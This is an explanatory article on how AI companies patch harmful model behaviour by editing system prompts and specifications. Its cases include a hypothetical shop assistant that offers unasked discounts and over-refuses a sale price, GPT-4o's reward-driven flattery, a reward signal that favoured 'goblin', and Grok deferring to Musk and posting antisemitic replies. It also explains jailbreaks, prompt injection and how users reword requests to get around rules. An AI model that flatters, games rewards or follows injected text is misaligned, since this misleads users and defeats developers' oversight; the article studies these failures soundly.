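# Hot-fixing harmful model behaviour by editing system prompts and specifications

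## What is a prompt or specification patch?

A prompt patch, also called a hot-fix, is a change that a developer makes to an AI model's system prompt after release to stop a harmful or unwanted behaviour. The system prompt is text that the developer places before each conversation to tell the model how to behave. A specification patch changes the specification, or spec, which is a company's general account of how its models should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its spec the Model Spec and announced the latest version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its spec a constitution.

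Both kinds of patch are ordinary prose, so writing one takes no programming. Providers can revise system prompts at short notice and often do so in response to problems, according to *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of 287 papers on such instructions.

A patch is usually a line or two in a long document about other things. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) measured 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, from 62 vendors and found that those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. Across the whole collection, about 58% of the words dealt with tools and procedures and about 5% with safety policy. These percentages are approximate because the sorting was automatic and was right on only 35 of 48 passages in a check.

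### What the model receives

A hypothetical lamp shop answers customers through a chat window, using a model that it pays a larger company to access. The answer a customer gets depends on the model's weights, the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any filters around the model.

A model's weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The company that trains the model controls them. It first trains the model on a large amount of general text, then post-trains it to shape how it answers and what it refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in post-training, engineers train the model on examples of ideal responses, then have it write its own responses, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI scores responses partly on their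 agreement with the Model Spec.

The shop writes a system prompt, and the model's maker may add another. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes "system" messages, which only OpenAI can add, from "developer" messages, which come from the business that builds the application. Both are system prompts in the ordinary sense, and the business may not know that OpenAI's message exists. The customer writes only part of the conversation. The rest consists of the model's earlier replies and whatever its tools retrieve, such as a delivery record or a web page, so strangers may have written some of it. A filter, or classifier, is a separate model or rule that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. The model's maker and the shop may each run their own filters.

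When the customer presses "send", the shop's software and the model maker's servers put together one input. It starts with any message from the model's maker, followed by the shop's system prompt and descriptions of the tools the model may use, then the earlier messages and replies, and last the customer's new message. An input filter may then check the new message. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model produces a reply token by token. If the reply is a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. An output filter may check the finished reply before the customer sees it.

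The model processes the whole conversation again for each new message, including the system prompt. A prompt edit therefore takes effect with the next message, without any change to the weights. Earlier replies also stay in the conversation, so a promise the model made before the edit is still part of its input.

*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of system prompts in 88 commercial products, describes the system prompt as invisible to the end user and persistent across conversations. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reports that most providers also instruct their models never to disclose it.

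A model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, so it needs a rule for which instruction to follow when two conflict. Model makers train models to follow an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's version, the spec's unbreakable rules come first, then OpenAI's system messages, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's. Web pages and other tool results have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions of the spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the October 2026 revision left this order essentially unchanged. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports OpenAI's description of the same division of control: the company sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users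 direct the work.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two common ways to upset the order. A jailbreak is input from a user that gets the model to do what its developer has told or trained it not to do. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads. For example, a web article might end with an instruction to forward private data from the user's email. In that case the user has done nothing wrong and may be the victim.

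### Ways to stop a behaviour

Suppose the lamp shop finds that its assistant has been giving away discounts. Its system prompt has been this:

> You are the assistant for a lamp shop. Help customers choose products and answer questions about orders. Be friendly and try to close the sale.

A customer writes that a brass desk lamp costs a little more than they meant to spend, and asks whether it is in stock. The model confirms that it is and offers ten per cent off. Nobody told it to do so, though one can guess that the instruction to close the sale had something to do with it. The shop adds a line:

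> You are the assistant for a lamp shop. Help customers choose products and answer questions about orders. Be friendly and try to close the sale. Never offer discounts.

When the next customer asks the same question, the model is the same, but its input differs by three words because of the patch. If the patch works, the model replies with the stock level and doesn't discuss the price.

The shop had other options, at least in principle.

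| Fix | What changes | Who can make it | Time to ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt edit | The text at the top of each input | Whoever writes that system prompt | Hours or less |
| Filter change | A check on inputs or outputs | Whoever runs the filter | Hours for a simple rule, longer for a trained classifier |
| Rollback | The whole model, back to an earlier version | The model's maker, or the shop if the old version is still on offer | About a day in one case at OpenAI |
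| Retraining | The weights | The model's maker | Weeks to months |

The lamp shop has no control over retraining, but it might use a filter to block any reply that quotes a price below the catalogue's. A rollback would help only if the discounts had begun with a new version of the model, and it would also undo that version's improvements.

OpenAI used two of these fixes, a prompt edit and a rollback, in April 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company concluded on a Sunday that something was wrong and changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began a rollback, which took around 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. Retraining takes longer. OpenAI had released five major updates to that model in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Each involved new post-training, followed by automated tests, trials by in-house experts,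 safety evaluations and a small experiment with real users. OpenAI could release an update sooner in an emergency, but it would still need those checks.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who worked on Claude's system prompts, called a prompt edit the "less robust but faster" way of solving problems in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). For example, Claude had picked up a habit in training of opening replies with "Certainly", so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt forbidding the word. Anthropic removed the line after later training ended the habit. Askell said that even a line telling the model "never" to do something would not stop the behaviour entirely. The hope was to reduce it from perhaps 20 or 30 per cent of the time to a couple of per cent.

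A prompt patch also reaches only the products that use that prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that updates to the prompt in its own apps do not apply to the API, the service through which other businesses build on Claude. If the lamp shop used Claude, a patch to Anthropic's app would not affect it, whereas a newly trained model would bring the correction to every business that adopted it.

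A specification edit is hard to place in the table. The company can publish one in a day, but training may lag behind the specification, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as "an interface, not an implementation". A new sentence in the spec may therefore leave the deployed model unchanged.

### A rule's wording and its purpose

A week after the patch, a customer of the lamp shop mentions three earlier purchases and asks for a "loyalty adjustment" of ten per cent. The customer may be honest, since some shops do have loyalty schemes. Because the message does not contain the word "discount", the shop's new rule might not apply if read literally, and the instructions to be friendly and close the sale still do. But the rule's purpose plainly covers the request, since the shop wants to sell its lamps at the listed price, whatever a reduction is called. A human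 shop assistant would see this at once from knowing why shops make such rules. The model has to infer it from the rule's three words and whatever it learned in training.

Under OpenAI's spec, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and should set aside a user's request that conflicts with the implied intent of a higher-ranking instruction. In one example, a car-sales assistant's instructions only authorise it to offer deals from a catalogue. If a user demands a car for $1, the assistant should decline, even though the instructions don't mention a minimum price. Lin and colleagues cite a real case in which a dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for $1, which they attribute to missing constraints on its behaviour. The October 2026 spec discusses letter and spirit at greater length, and Mowshowitz points to a new note that the model should not get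 round a prohibition by delegation or indirect action. The spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and testing is needed to find out how far a given model does so.

The shop could also write a better rule, such as "Never agree to a price below the listed one, whatever the reduction is called." That covers the loyalty adjustment, coupons and price-matching, but it does not clearly cover free delivery or a free bulb. The original line also causes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble forbidden ones. During the shop's January sale, a customer asks for the sale price of the brass lamp, and the assistant declines to give it even though it is on the shop's home page. Testing the patch only on customers who ask for discounts would not reveal this problem.

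### Unwanted behaviour and sought behaviour

The customer who asked about stock only wanted an answer and got a discount without seeking one, so a patch that changes the model's habit is enough for customers like them. Many real patches are of this kind. Willison (2026) recorded a line in the instructions for OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, that forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons and several other creatures unless the user's query truly calls for it, and few users have any reason to work around that rule.

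Once customers hear that the lamp shop's assistant sometimes gives discounts, some will ask for one, and some of those refused will reword the request and try again, since they lose nothing by trying. The shop then needs a different measure of the patch's success, because people are trying to get around it. A slip rate of 2% is good for a verbal habit. But if a rule against discounts fails on 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the probability that a person who tries 50 times succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, which mostly helps the customers, because they can learn from each refusal and share the phrasing that worked.

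OpenAI's lists of risks come close to this distinction. The 2025 spec separates cases where the model mistakes its goal or bungles the task from cases where it causes harm by doing what a user or developer asked. The 2026 version, in Mowshowitz's summary, lists failures that originate with the model, harmful instructions from users or developers, and manipulation by third parties. The last category matters for patches because the user may share the developer's aims while the author of a web page does not. For any patch, it therefore matters whether anyone who can put text in front of the model wants the behaviour the patch forbids.

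Sometimes that person wrote the system prompt. Lin and colleagues describe two developers whom a Shanghai court sent to prison for writing system prompts that bypassed a model's ethical constraints so that their companion app would produce prohibited content for profit. A better system prompt can't help when the person writing it wants the harm, so the model's maker has to impose any restraint, through training, filters or withdrawing access.

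## How have developers used prompt edits to stop harmful behaviour?

Developers were patching AI products with text before most users had heard of system prompts. In July 2022, after complaints that its image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for words like "CEO", OpenAI announced a fix for requests that did not specify a person's race or sex. Users who asked for pictures of people holding signs saw stray words such as "black" and "female" on some of the signs, and concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to requests. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat insulted several users and declared its love for a newspaper reporter, although its system prompt, which a student had extracted, already instructed it to avoid controversy. Microsoft responded mainly by limiting conversations to five exchanges, because the problems tended to occur in long ones.

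Prompt edits are better documented from 2025 onwards. Anthropic publishes most of the prompt for its own apps, xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's, and users have extracted many others.

### Grok in February 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 3 model in February 2025. That week, users of Musk's social network X asked the chatbot who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and posted screenshots in which it named Donald Trump or Musk. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and chief engineer, called the answers a "really terrible and bad failure". The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) describes the response as a quick fix: xAI added an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause.

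An instruction like this is quick to write because its author doesn't need to know why the model misbehaves. But it doesn't change how the model answers related questions. Grok named Trump, Musk and Putin when users asked it about threats to the United States, and a ban on discussing the death penalty would not change that answer. Two days after The Decoder's first report, Nolan (2025) wrote in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI had patched the problem. Neither account gives a cause, and it is unclear whether the permanent fix ever came.

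The same weekend, users found a new line in the instructions for Grok's web searches: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok had been naming both men as leading spreaders of misinformation on X. Babuschkin said that an employee who used to work at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and that reviewers had missed it before a larger update. xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. The removal seems to have worked, at least when Nolan then asked Grok about Musk and misinformation. Grok answered that Musk does amplify disinformation, though he was "not the top dog".

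By 13 April the answer had changed again. The Decoder found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now called the question of the biggest spreader inconclusive, even when the reporter rephrased it or asked follow-ups. The Decoder inferred that xAI had altered the model on purpose. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company could see whether the change was in a prompt or in the weights. A reporter's test conversations are also weak evidence about a system whose answers vary. Amanda Askell of Anthropic made this point about user reports in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, saying that a request that succeeded once, two months ago, may only ever have succeeded half the time.

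### Flattery and goblins at OpenAI

OpenAI's response to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 is a clearer case of a prompt edit used as a stopgap. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Friday 25 April. The updated model praised whatever users wrote, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This worried OpenAI because many people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice. The company edited the system prompt late on Sunday and began a day-long rollback of the update on Monday.

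OpenAI did not publish the edit. Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks system prompts, asked whether anyone had both versions of the prompt, and a well-known jailbreaker did. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt included the sentence "Try to match the user's vibe". The replacement instructed the model to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

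The prompt edit was a temporary workaround during the rollback, and OpenAI later said that the line about vibes had not caused the flattery. Other observers told Willison that the line had been in the prompt long before the flattery became a problem. Comparing the two texts does make the line look suspect, and OpenAI at first encouraged that suspicion. OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote.

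OpenAI traced the cause to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the new signal weakened the main one, which had limited flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It also admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly "off" before release. It said it launched anyway because the other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model.

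The effect of the prompt edit is hard to judge. OpenAI wrote that the edit was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gave no measurements, and its release process at the time included no test for sycophancy. The edit was also the only fix in place for less than a day before the rollback began. The lasting fix was the return to the earlier model, which was handling all GPT-4o traffic by 2 May.

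A year later, OpenAI used a prompt line to ban Codex from mentioning goblins and other creatures, a much less serious habit, and published a fuller account of where the habit came from. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company later noticed that the word was concentrated in conversations where users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

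The Nerdy personality's system prompt, which called for playful language, was partly responsible for the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The rest came from a reward signal OpenAI had designed to train the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that engineers checked, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to conversations where the Nerdy setting was off, probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's answers that mentioned these creatures as training examples.

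OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and employees who tested it in Codex immediately noticed the goblins, so they added the prompt line. The line is a stopgap until a model trained without the faulty signal can replace GPT-5.5. OpenAI also published a command that runs Codex without the line for users who like the creatures, which a company can reasonably do when removing the patch harms nobody.

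### Grok in May and July 2025

In Grok's next two incidents the instructions were the source of the trouble, so xAI's main remedy was to take text out.

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. A user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the remarks stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. Late on Thursday, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. Grok gave one user a purported text of the edit, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions may be invented.

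For the second time in three months, someone at xAI had changed the live prompt without approval. Prompts are useful for emergency repairs because they are easy to change, but this also makes them easy to misuse. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These measures dealt with who could edit the prompt but did not ensure that approved edits would be good.

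Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI added two instructions to Grok's system prompt. Political Wire's *Musk’s AI Model Updated to Be More ‘Politically Incorrect’* (2025), citing The Verge, reports that xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and deleted the "politically incorrect" line.

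Most observers thought the line was the cause. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. Late that Friday, xAI gave a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update to the code surrounding Grok at about 11 p.m. on Monday 7 July. The update added deprecated instructions to Grok's input for 16 hours.

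xAI's engineers identified three harmful lines by running ablations, which means removing parts of the text and checking whether the behaviour changes. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to write engaging, human-sounding replies. xAI said that together these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce whatever leanings were in a thread, including hate speech.

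None of the three is the line xAI deleted on Tuesday. The timing supports the company's account, since the deleted line had been in place for a day or more before the worst posts appeared, while the faulty update had gone live only the night before. But xAI gave no figures for its experiments and had an obvious interest in blaming a coding error rather than a deliberate choice. The two explanations could also both be true, since a model newly allowed to be politically incorrect might well respond worse to an old instruction to copy the tone of extremists.

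Within days of the deletion, xAI released Grok 4, whose prompt again allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) points out. If that wording had been enough to produce the July posts, Grok 4 should have produced similar posts on a similar scale. The problems xAI reported with Grok 4 were much narrower, which further supports the company's account somewhat, though a different model may respond differently to the same words.

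When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a contested subject, it often searched X for Musk's posts first, although nothing in its prompt instructed it to. Willison and others reproduced this with a question about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. If users asked whom "one" should support, instead of asking for Grok's own opinion, it gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and, because xAI had made it, looked for the company's view.

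The other habit came from the 8 July incident. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found a popular joke about the incident and answered "MechaHitler". xAI had removed the instructions that caused the original posts, but it could not remove the record of those posts from the internet, where searches could still add it to the model's input.

On 13 July xAI added a note to Grok's prompt admitting that deferring to Musk was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later it changed the instructions, and Willison (2025) reproduced the edits. One new line required responses to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A longer passage said that outside sources on Grok's identity "cannot be trusted" and told Grok to avoid searching for them.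 xAI later added ", even when asked" to the end of that passage, which suggests that the first version did not cover users who explicitly requested a search.

Press accounts conflict on whether xAI removed Grok's permission to be politically incorrect. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it still in the published prompt after the 15 July edit, while BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI appeared to have removed it. Both could be right, because xAI kept more than one prompt file and edited them separately.

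Engadget reported that some users criticised the fix, called for the return of "MechaHitler" and complained to Grok that its makers had lobotomised it. Musk had said on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that users deliberately provoked some of the worst posts. Removing the lines made Grok less likely to comply, but it gave those users no reason to stop trying.

### Claude's disappearing lines

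Anthropic's prompts have caused less scandal, but they are better examples of what happens to patches over time. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compares a system prompt to warning signs, which often hint that somebody once did the forbidden thing.

In *Claude's System Prompt*, Breunig (2025) identified several instructions that looked like hot-fixes in the Claude 3.7 prompt, which a user had extracted in May 2025. When asked to count the letters in a word, Claude was to number each letter before answering. Given a classic puzzle, it was to quote every condition before answering, in case the user had quietly changed one. It was also to avoid hackneyed imagery in poems, and to know that Donald Trump had become president in January 2025, a few months after its training data ended.

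When Claude 4 appeared later that month, Breunig compared the two prompts and reported that the old fixes were gone. Claude 4 still gave the right answer to a well-known trick question about the number of Rs in "strawberry". Breunig inferred that Anthropic had trained the model to behave as the deleted lines required.

The inference is reasonable and matches what Askell said about the line against "Certainly". Askell also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that developers could turn the effect of any system prompt into training data to build the behaviour into the model. But Breunig's check of a famous question is weak evidence about the rest of the list, and developers can remove a line from a published prompt for other reasons.

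Anthropic's later prompts supply some of those reasons. A correction about recent events expires when a new model has learned about them. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that the prompt for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, still had a line on Trump's presidency, and that Anthropic dropped it in April, when the model's knowledge reached January 2026. (By August a prompt for Claude Opus 5 had a new correction of this kind, Willison (2026) noted, about the US government's temporary export controls on two of Anthropic's models.)

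Other lines that disappeared from the prompt may only have moved. The September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool that lets Claude end abusive conversations, yet the model could still describe the rules for using it. Claude said the rules came from another block of instructions, which Anthropic does not publish on the same page as the prompt. Anthropic also removed a passage meant to keep users from becoming too dependent on Claude. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) wondered whether the passage had ended conversations too abruptly or reduced use of the product, rather than assuming that training had made it unnecessary.

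A habit that seemed fixed can also come back. The Opus 4.6 prompt instructed Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic removed the instruction for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed this was because the new model no longer overused them. In September, Anthropic restored the instruction in the prompt for Fable 5.1 and added an explanation that such words sound disingenuous. Breunig guesses that the habit was hard to train out or that someone reported it too late for training.

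Developers add lines to system prompts when new problems appear. Claude 4's prompt told the model never to open a reply by calling the user's question or idea good, great or fascinating. Breunig read this as a reaction to the GPT-4o episode, which had happened about a month earlier, too recently for Anthropic to have trained against it. This is also an inference, though the timing fits.

Anthropic has also used prompt edits where the stakes were much higher. In *Claude Fable 5*, a safety report on the model it launched in June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It wrote that updates to the claude.ai prompt had "largely dealt with" these problems and that it was working on them in training. Until that work was done, businesses that used the API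 did not have the fix. Fable 5.1's prompt added another instruction that Claude should not tell people that self-harm works or helps, even if they say so first.

### A rule that expects rewording

Most of these fixes deal with habits that users never asked for, but one that Anthropic published on 1 September 2026 limits what Claude does when asked. The prompt in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) bars Claude from writing out the words of songs, poems, books or articles, "in whole or in part".

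Much of the rule addresses workarounds, such as requests for only the last lines or the chorus, and melodies written out note by note. It also applies to a user who pastes in lines one at a time and describes them as their own song, so it may affect actual songwriters. Works first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of a work's date "rather than the person's say-so", and decline when unsure. After one refusal, Claude "keeps declining narrower or reworded versions" for the rest of the conversation and offers to describe or analyse the work instead.

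The rule also covers pictures, including those Claude draws with code. Claude is not to draw a famous character even if the user describes it without naming it or asks for a different pose or colour. It is also not to explain how to make an original drawing look more like the protected character, since a user could arrive at the forbidden picture through a series of corrections.

The lamp shop's "Never offer discounts" left its assistant to work out what else counted as a discount. Anthropic's rule lists many of the variations in advance. It also makes a refusal carry over to later messages, to deal with users who reword a request and try again. That protection lasts only as long as the conversation, because a new chat has no record of the refusal.

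Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, tried an example that Anthropic had put in the prompt, a request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognised Sonic, declined to draw him and offered a skateboarding axolotl instead, as in the example. This confirms that the prompt was in effect, but it is little evidence of how Claude would handle other characters or phrasings, because the prompt already contained the response to this request.

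Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence and linked the rule to a lawsuit. According to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026), units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued Anthropic late on Friday 28 August, which was four days before the prompt's date. But the link is Willison's inference. Anthropic had had cause to worry about lyrics since 2023, when Universal Music brought a similar case, as Claims Journal's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over Songs Used in AI Training* (2026) notes. The new suit also concerns the use of songs in training, which a rule about Claude's answers can't undo. Nor was the rule wholly new. According to Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, a leaked prompt for the previous model already barred Claude from reproducing lyrics and kept quotations from any source under 15 words.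 The lawsuit may have prompted the stricter wording, or Anthropic may have planned it for the new model anyway.

### The life of a patch

Typically, users or employees notice a bad habit, and the developer adds a line to the prompt, usually within days, then looks for the cause. If the cause lies in training, the developer changes the training or goes back to an older model, and the line becomes unnecessary. If a later model picks up the same habit, as Claude did with "honestly", the developer adds the line again. Developers need this stopgap even after they have found the cause, because a model already in training can have the same fault, as the goblin line shows.

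xAI stopped Grok's "white genocide" replies by removing the prompt instruction that caused them, and did not need to retrain the model. The GPT-4o case shows that a developer can easily mistake a problem caused by training for one caused by the prompt, because a suspicious line in the prompt is much easier to find than a badly weighted reward signal.

Rules against things that some users want seem to last longer. Claude 4's prompt forbade help with malicious code "even if the user claims it is for educational purposes", and Fable 5.1's prompt had an equivalent rule more than a year later. Anthropic greatly expanded its child-safety instructions in April 2026, and by September they included a warning not to explain where the line is when refusing, because that "teaches how to reframe around it". Training may well have improved Claude's behaviour in both areas, but people keep making these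 requests however well the model behaves, so Anthropic has less reason to delete these rules than it had to delete the rule against "Certainly".

Few of these fixes faced users who were trying to defeat them. Some people had enjoyed GPT-4o's praise, but there are no reports of a campaign to get around the new prompt and bring it back, and OpenAI gave users who liked the goblins a way to switch that patch off. People did try to trip Claude up with counting questions and altered puzzles, but they have nothing further to exploit once a model learns to count. The clearest opposition came after Grok's antisemitic posts, when users openly asked for the old behaviour, although the reports don't measure how often they succeeded. Anthropic wrote its rules on lyrics, malicious code and child safety for people who would keep trying to get around them. xAI faced many more such people when users used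 Grok's image tools to make sexualised pictures of real people.

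## What does editing a specification change?

Editing a prompt changes a model's next input, but editing a specification usually doesn't, because the specification is not part of the conversation. Suppose the company that makes the lamp shop's model adds a rule to its specification that the model must never promise a price the business has not authorised. The next customer who asks for a "loyalty adjustment" gets an answer from the same weights and the same system prompt as the day before. The new rule can affect that customer only if the company trains a model with it, or if a model in the product reads it during use.

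OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list new system prompts, retrained models and new versions of the Model Spec as separate changes. One entry, from January 2026, announces a new system prompt that makes GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The spec's style can make these kinds of change hard to tell apart. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI described most of the text as "direct instructions to the model", but five months later it wrote that the spec was mainly for humans. Both descriptions make sense if the instructions reach the model through training.

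The difference matters to regulators too, since some have begun to treat instruction text as a way to control AI. Neumann and colleagues warn that regulating this text does not guarantee control over a model's behaviour.

### Training a model on a policy

OpenAI's best-documented way of training on written rules is deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). They developed it for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. It has five steps:

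1. Engineers start with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training. They collect user requests and sort them by subject, such as self-harm.
2. They give the model each request together with the policy on that subject, and have it reason about how the policy applies before it answers.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the engineers discard the poor ones.
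4. They delete the policy from the remaining examples and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model learns to recall the relevant rules without seeing them.
5. The model then answers more requests, and the second model scores the answers against the policy to guide further training. The second model doesn't see the reasoning at this stage, because rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to write misleading thoughts that score well.

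Training puts the policy's effect in the weights, so if OpenAI edits the policy the next day, the model still reflects the old version. To update it, engineers have to generate new examples, train again and repeat the pre-release checks. The method does save some time because a model writes the examples, so nobody has to label thousands of answers by hand.

Anthropic's approach is older. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues used a list of principles to train a model. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the researchers chose the principles ad hoc, and the list had fewer than 350 words. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. The model then wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge picked the one in each pair that better fitted a randomly drawn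 principle. The researchers used these choices to train a scoring model, whose scores guided further training.

Anthropic wrote a more substantial constitution for the first Claude model it released, in 2023, and published a much longer one in January 2026. Anthropic said when it announced the 2026 document that Claude itself uses it to produce training material, including conversations to which the constitution is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. As in OpenAI's method, the text shapes the examples and scores, which then change the model's weights.

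The effect of one new sentence is hard to predict in such a process. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), written before the current constitution, complained that Anthropic combined several training methods, so outsiders could not tell how much each one shaped the finished model. It also objected that Claude decides how to balance competing principles, which leaves its behaviour unspecified when they conflict. Claude will weigh a new rule against other considerations unless Anthropic makes the rule one of its few absolute prohibitions.

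OpenAI admits to similar uncertainty. Its spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so some lag is deliberate. OpenAI also gives reasons a model may depart from the spec even after training has caught up. Training can accidentally teach a conflicting habit, and it can't cover every situation that arises in use. A model can also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, then go wrong in an unfamiliar case. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps with this last problem but doesn't completely solve it.

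### Reading a policy during use

An edit takes effect at once if a model reads the policy each time it runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, two classifiers released in October 2025 that anyone can download and run, work this way. A developer supplies a written policy and a piece of content, such as a user's message or a chatbot's reply, and the classifier decides whether the content breaks the policy and gives its reasoning. The developer can change what counts as a violation by rewriting the policy alone, whereas a conventional classifier learns a fixed set of categories from labelled examples and has to be retrained to change them.

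If the lamp shop used one to filter out low prices, and it started flagging correct sale prices in January, the shop could add an exception that afternoon. The assistant itself would be no less likely to offer discounts.

OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that this flexible approach has drawbacks. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate on complex risks, and a reasoning model is slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI's own systems therefore use small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look.

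A model can also misread a policy that is in its input. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe a test in which GPT-5 Thinking grades other models' replies with the whole Model Spec in its input. They found that the grader was more accurate when each test question came with a short note on what compliance meant in that case. The test also illustrates the difference between the two routes. If OpenAI changed a rule in the spec, the grader would apply the new rule once it had the edited version, but the models it grades would lose marks for breaking a rule they had not been trained to follow.

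### Changes to the Model Spec after harm

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when GPT-4o began to flatter users in April 2025. Strengthening the wording would have left in place the training signals that had outweighed the existing rule. OpenAI concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own", added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems.

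OpenAI used both training and changes to its spec to improve how its models respond to users in mental distress. On 3 October 2025, it released a version of GPT-5 Instant that it had trained to recognise signs of distress better and to calm conversations down. On 27 October, it extended the spec's section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, with examples of replies that acknowledge a person's feelings without endorsing false beliefs. It also added a section discouraging language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. This section is at the root level, so neither businesses nor users can override it. At least some of the new text described behaviour that OpenAI was already training, so that part of the fix was released more than three weeks before the spec changed.

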